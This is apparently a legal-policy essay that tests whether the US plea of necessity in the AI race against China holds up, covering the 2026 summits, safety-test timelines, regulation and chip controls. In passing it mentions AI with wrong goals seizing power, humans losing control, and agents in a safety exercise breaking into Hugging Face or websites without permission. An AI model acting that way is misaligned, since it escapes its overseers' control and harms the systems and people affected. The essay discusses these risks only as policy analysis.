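### Keeping the plea only for the least dangerous response

Robinson cites a Florida law that let someone who provoked a fight defend himself if he reasonably feared death or serious injury and had first exhausted every reasonable means of escape.

The "only way" condition in Article 25 already seems to require every state to use a lawful measure if one is available. Tribunals and scholars have considered softer readings, but a state that contributed to the emergency could lose the benefit of them. The Enron committee gave the example of a lawful measure that is less likely to work than an unlawful one. In that case, an innocent state might be free to choose the unlawful measure, while a state at fault would have to choose the lawful one.

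That could leave its citizens much less protected. On the committee's figures, the lawful measure offers an expected 30 per cent of full protection and the unlawful one 81 per cent. The rule therefore needs a limit, and Manton's minimum threshold of effectiveness could supply one. A state at fault would then have to accept a weaker defence only if it met that threshold.

Third countries gain more from this rule than from compensation, because it reduces the danger they face instead of paying for it afterwards.

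### Getting the plea back

Most of the American provocation laws that Robinson lists restored the right of self-defence to someone who started a fight if he withdrew and made this clear to his opponent, but the opponent kept attacking. Iowa also restored it if the opponent's response was grossly disproportionate. Many states never restored it to someone who started the fight in order to have an excuse for using force.

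A state could withdraw by offering to end the conduct that alarmed its rival in return for limits that both sides could check. If the rival refused fair terms and kept racing, the state could plead necessity again. Iowa's rule also makes sense between states. For example, if China responded to the chip controls by invading Taiwan, Washington would not have to lift the controls before helping to defend the island.

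This rule would put citizens at little risk, since their government can make an offer in a few weeks without disarming. But a government could design an offer for its rival to refuse. One check, which the Baruch Plan would probably have failed, is to ask whether the government would accept the same terms if it were behind.

| Rule for a state at fault | Citizens of that state | Third countries |
|---|---|---|
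| It loses the plea | Undefended if the danger is real | Can claim full reparation, but face the same risk if the state races anyway |
| It keeps the plea and answers for creating the danger | Fully defended | Little help unless someone can make the state pay |
| It may use only the least dangerous response | Defended, perhaps less well | Face less risk |
| It must first try to undo the harm | Defended after a short delay | May escape the race altogether if the offer succeeds |

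A government can obey all of the last three rules by making a fair offer, choosing the mildest adequate defence if its rival refuses, and compensating others for the harm it does to them. That would be demanding, but it wouldn't leave citizens helpless, as forfeiture might. Forfeiture seems right only for a state that provoked a race as a pretext, and there is no evidence that either government did.

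### The talks of 2026

Under the strictest reading of "only way," racing does not qualify as long as an agreement with the rival is a real alternative. Washington and Beijing moved closer to such an agreement in the autumn of 2026 but were still not very close to one.

After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

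A hotline for accidents does not slow either country down. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire, the defender of chip controls, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

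Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They talked for about an hour and showed considerable personal warmth (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

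The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating even the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

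Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described this as a new move for him, but nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he also repeated "Whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for superintelligence. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the paper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

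These talks are too limited to count as a way of stopping the race. But the ICJ held it against Hungary that negotiations under way might have led to a solution, without requiring that they had succeeded. A government that pleads necessity in late 2026 therefore has to explain why it cannot wait for talks it has just praised.

Washington would also have trouble claiming to have withdrawn, because it issued its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A man who offers to stop fighting while throwing another punch has not withdrawn. Washington could reply that it was only closing a gap in an old rule, but it could have raised the gap with Beijing first.

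### Is racing the only way?

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, suggested an alternative that does not depend entirely on Beijing. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China.

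The two halves of his proposal are consistent if the controls keep China far enough behind for American companies to slow down safely. His company, Anthropic, has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so the policy suits it commercially. Beijing would also have to accept both a slower race and a lasting place behind the leader.

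Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is not in a state's own interest. They define a state as racing if the main goal of its AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a state will avoid anything that slows its own companies and try to slow its competitors.

They describe five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something at least as bad as 100 million deaths:

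- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- A small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- One state attacks another to stop it from winning.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1, to account for the added dangers and the chance that the winner could not dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does.

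On these numbers, though, a state should still race if it sees any chance that its rival will. It loses nothing by racing alone, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if both race. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

Suppose China would be 60 per cent likely to race if the United States raced, and 30 per cent likely if it held back. Racing is then worth 1.8 to the United States, and restraint is worth 2.1. If American restraint lowered the chance of China racing only to 50 per cent, restraint would be worth 1.5 and racing would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their payoffs beyond the order, but the example shows that their view requires the United States to have a fairly large influence on what China does.

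They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such rival exists. Trump pleads that China is one. They also concede that racing may be one of the few ways for a state to protect itself if the two sides can't agree to cooperate, and they do not estimate the chances of agreement. Their paper is a strong reply to anyone who treats the race as inevitable, but it does not show that a deal with Beijing is achievable.

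States have other options even without a treaty that limits AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest joint work on technical safety, preventing misuse and ways of checking compliance. They also consider threatening to sabotage a rival's project. They think this could work only for a time, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. It could also go badly wrong if a state misjudged what was inside a data centre and fired missiles at it.

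### Shortening safety tests

Suppose the United States lets companies test a new model for one month instead of four, arguing that China is close behind. Whether this is the only way to stay ahead depends on whether companies can develop the next model during testing. If they can, three more months of testing would leave the United States four months ahead, given the average lead of seven months that Epoch AI reports. If each model must pass its tests before work on the next can begin, the delays would add up to nine months by the third model, and American companies would have lost the lead.

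The less dangerous course is therefore to run the tests alongside development, which a government can arrange without Beijing's agreement. Companies would still have to contain the untested model, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they can agree on what a good test is, they might also agree on how long it should take. Until Washington has sought such an agreement, it has no good plea of necessity for shortening tests. An exception seems reasonable for a model that defenders urgently need during an actual attack, but hospitals and power companies could get such a model early without a public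 release.

### Blocking domestic regulation

The necessity plea is weakest when a government uses it to block AI regulation. If fifty different state rules slow companies down, Congress could pass a federal standard and override state laws only where the standard replaces them. But Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws without waiting for such a standard. That leaves a gap in protection that competition with China does not require. A state law that covers every model sold to the state's residents would also bind Chinese companies that sell there.

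Blocking regulation also obstructs the incident channel, the alternative that Washington has already accepted. If Triolo is right, the channel cannot work until each government makes its companies report serious accidents. The United States could rely on voluntary reports, but companies have a reason to keep embarrassing accidents quiet. A government that blocks reporting rules and then complains that talks with China have produced nothing is partly responsible for the failure.

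Citizens gain little from the necessity plea here, because they are among the first people at risk when a safety rule is removed. Trump told Douthat that he did not mind guardrails, so he no longer seems to think every rule would make the United States lose its lead.

### Keeping a lead through chip controls

Chip controls are harder to judge because they slow the rival without loosening any safeguard at home. If a state at fault may use only the least dangerous response, it should choose chip controls over shorter tests. But of all American conduct, the controls most clearly drove China to do without American suppliers, so a government that extends them may be adding to the danger it cites in its defense. Trump came close to admitting this after Shenzhen when he said of the chips, according to KJZZ, "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

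Lifting the controls now might not undo the harm. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could already buy with a licence, because China was building its own supply. An offer to sell more chips would therefore be worth less to Beijing than it would have been in 2022. It would be worth more if it also included equal limits on both countries' largest AI projects, checked by inspection. But Trump seems unlikely to make such an offer, since he said he would be content with no chips going to China at all.

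The controls also impose costs on third countries, and these are easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to countries including Brazil and Malaysia, so data centres there may lose Chinese customers. If Washington defended such a rule as necessary, the reasoning behind Article 27 would support compensation for those losses.

Whether the plea succeeds depends mostly on what the United States does with its lead. Under Amodei's proposal, American companies would use some of it to develop AI more slowly and carefully, so the controls would replace part of the race. A government that keeps the controls while resisting compulsory tests at home is using the lead to go faster, and it cannot defend the controls as necessary for safety.
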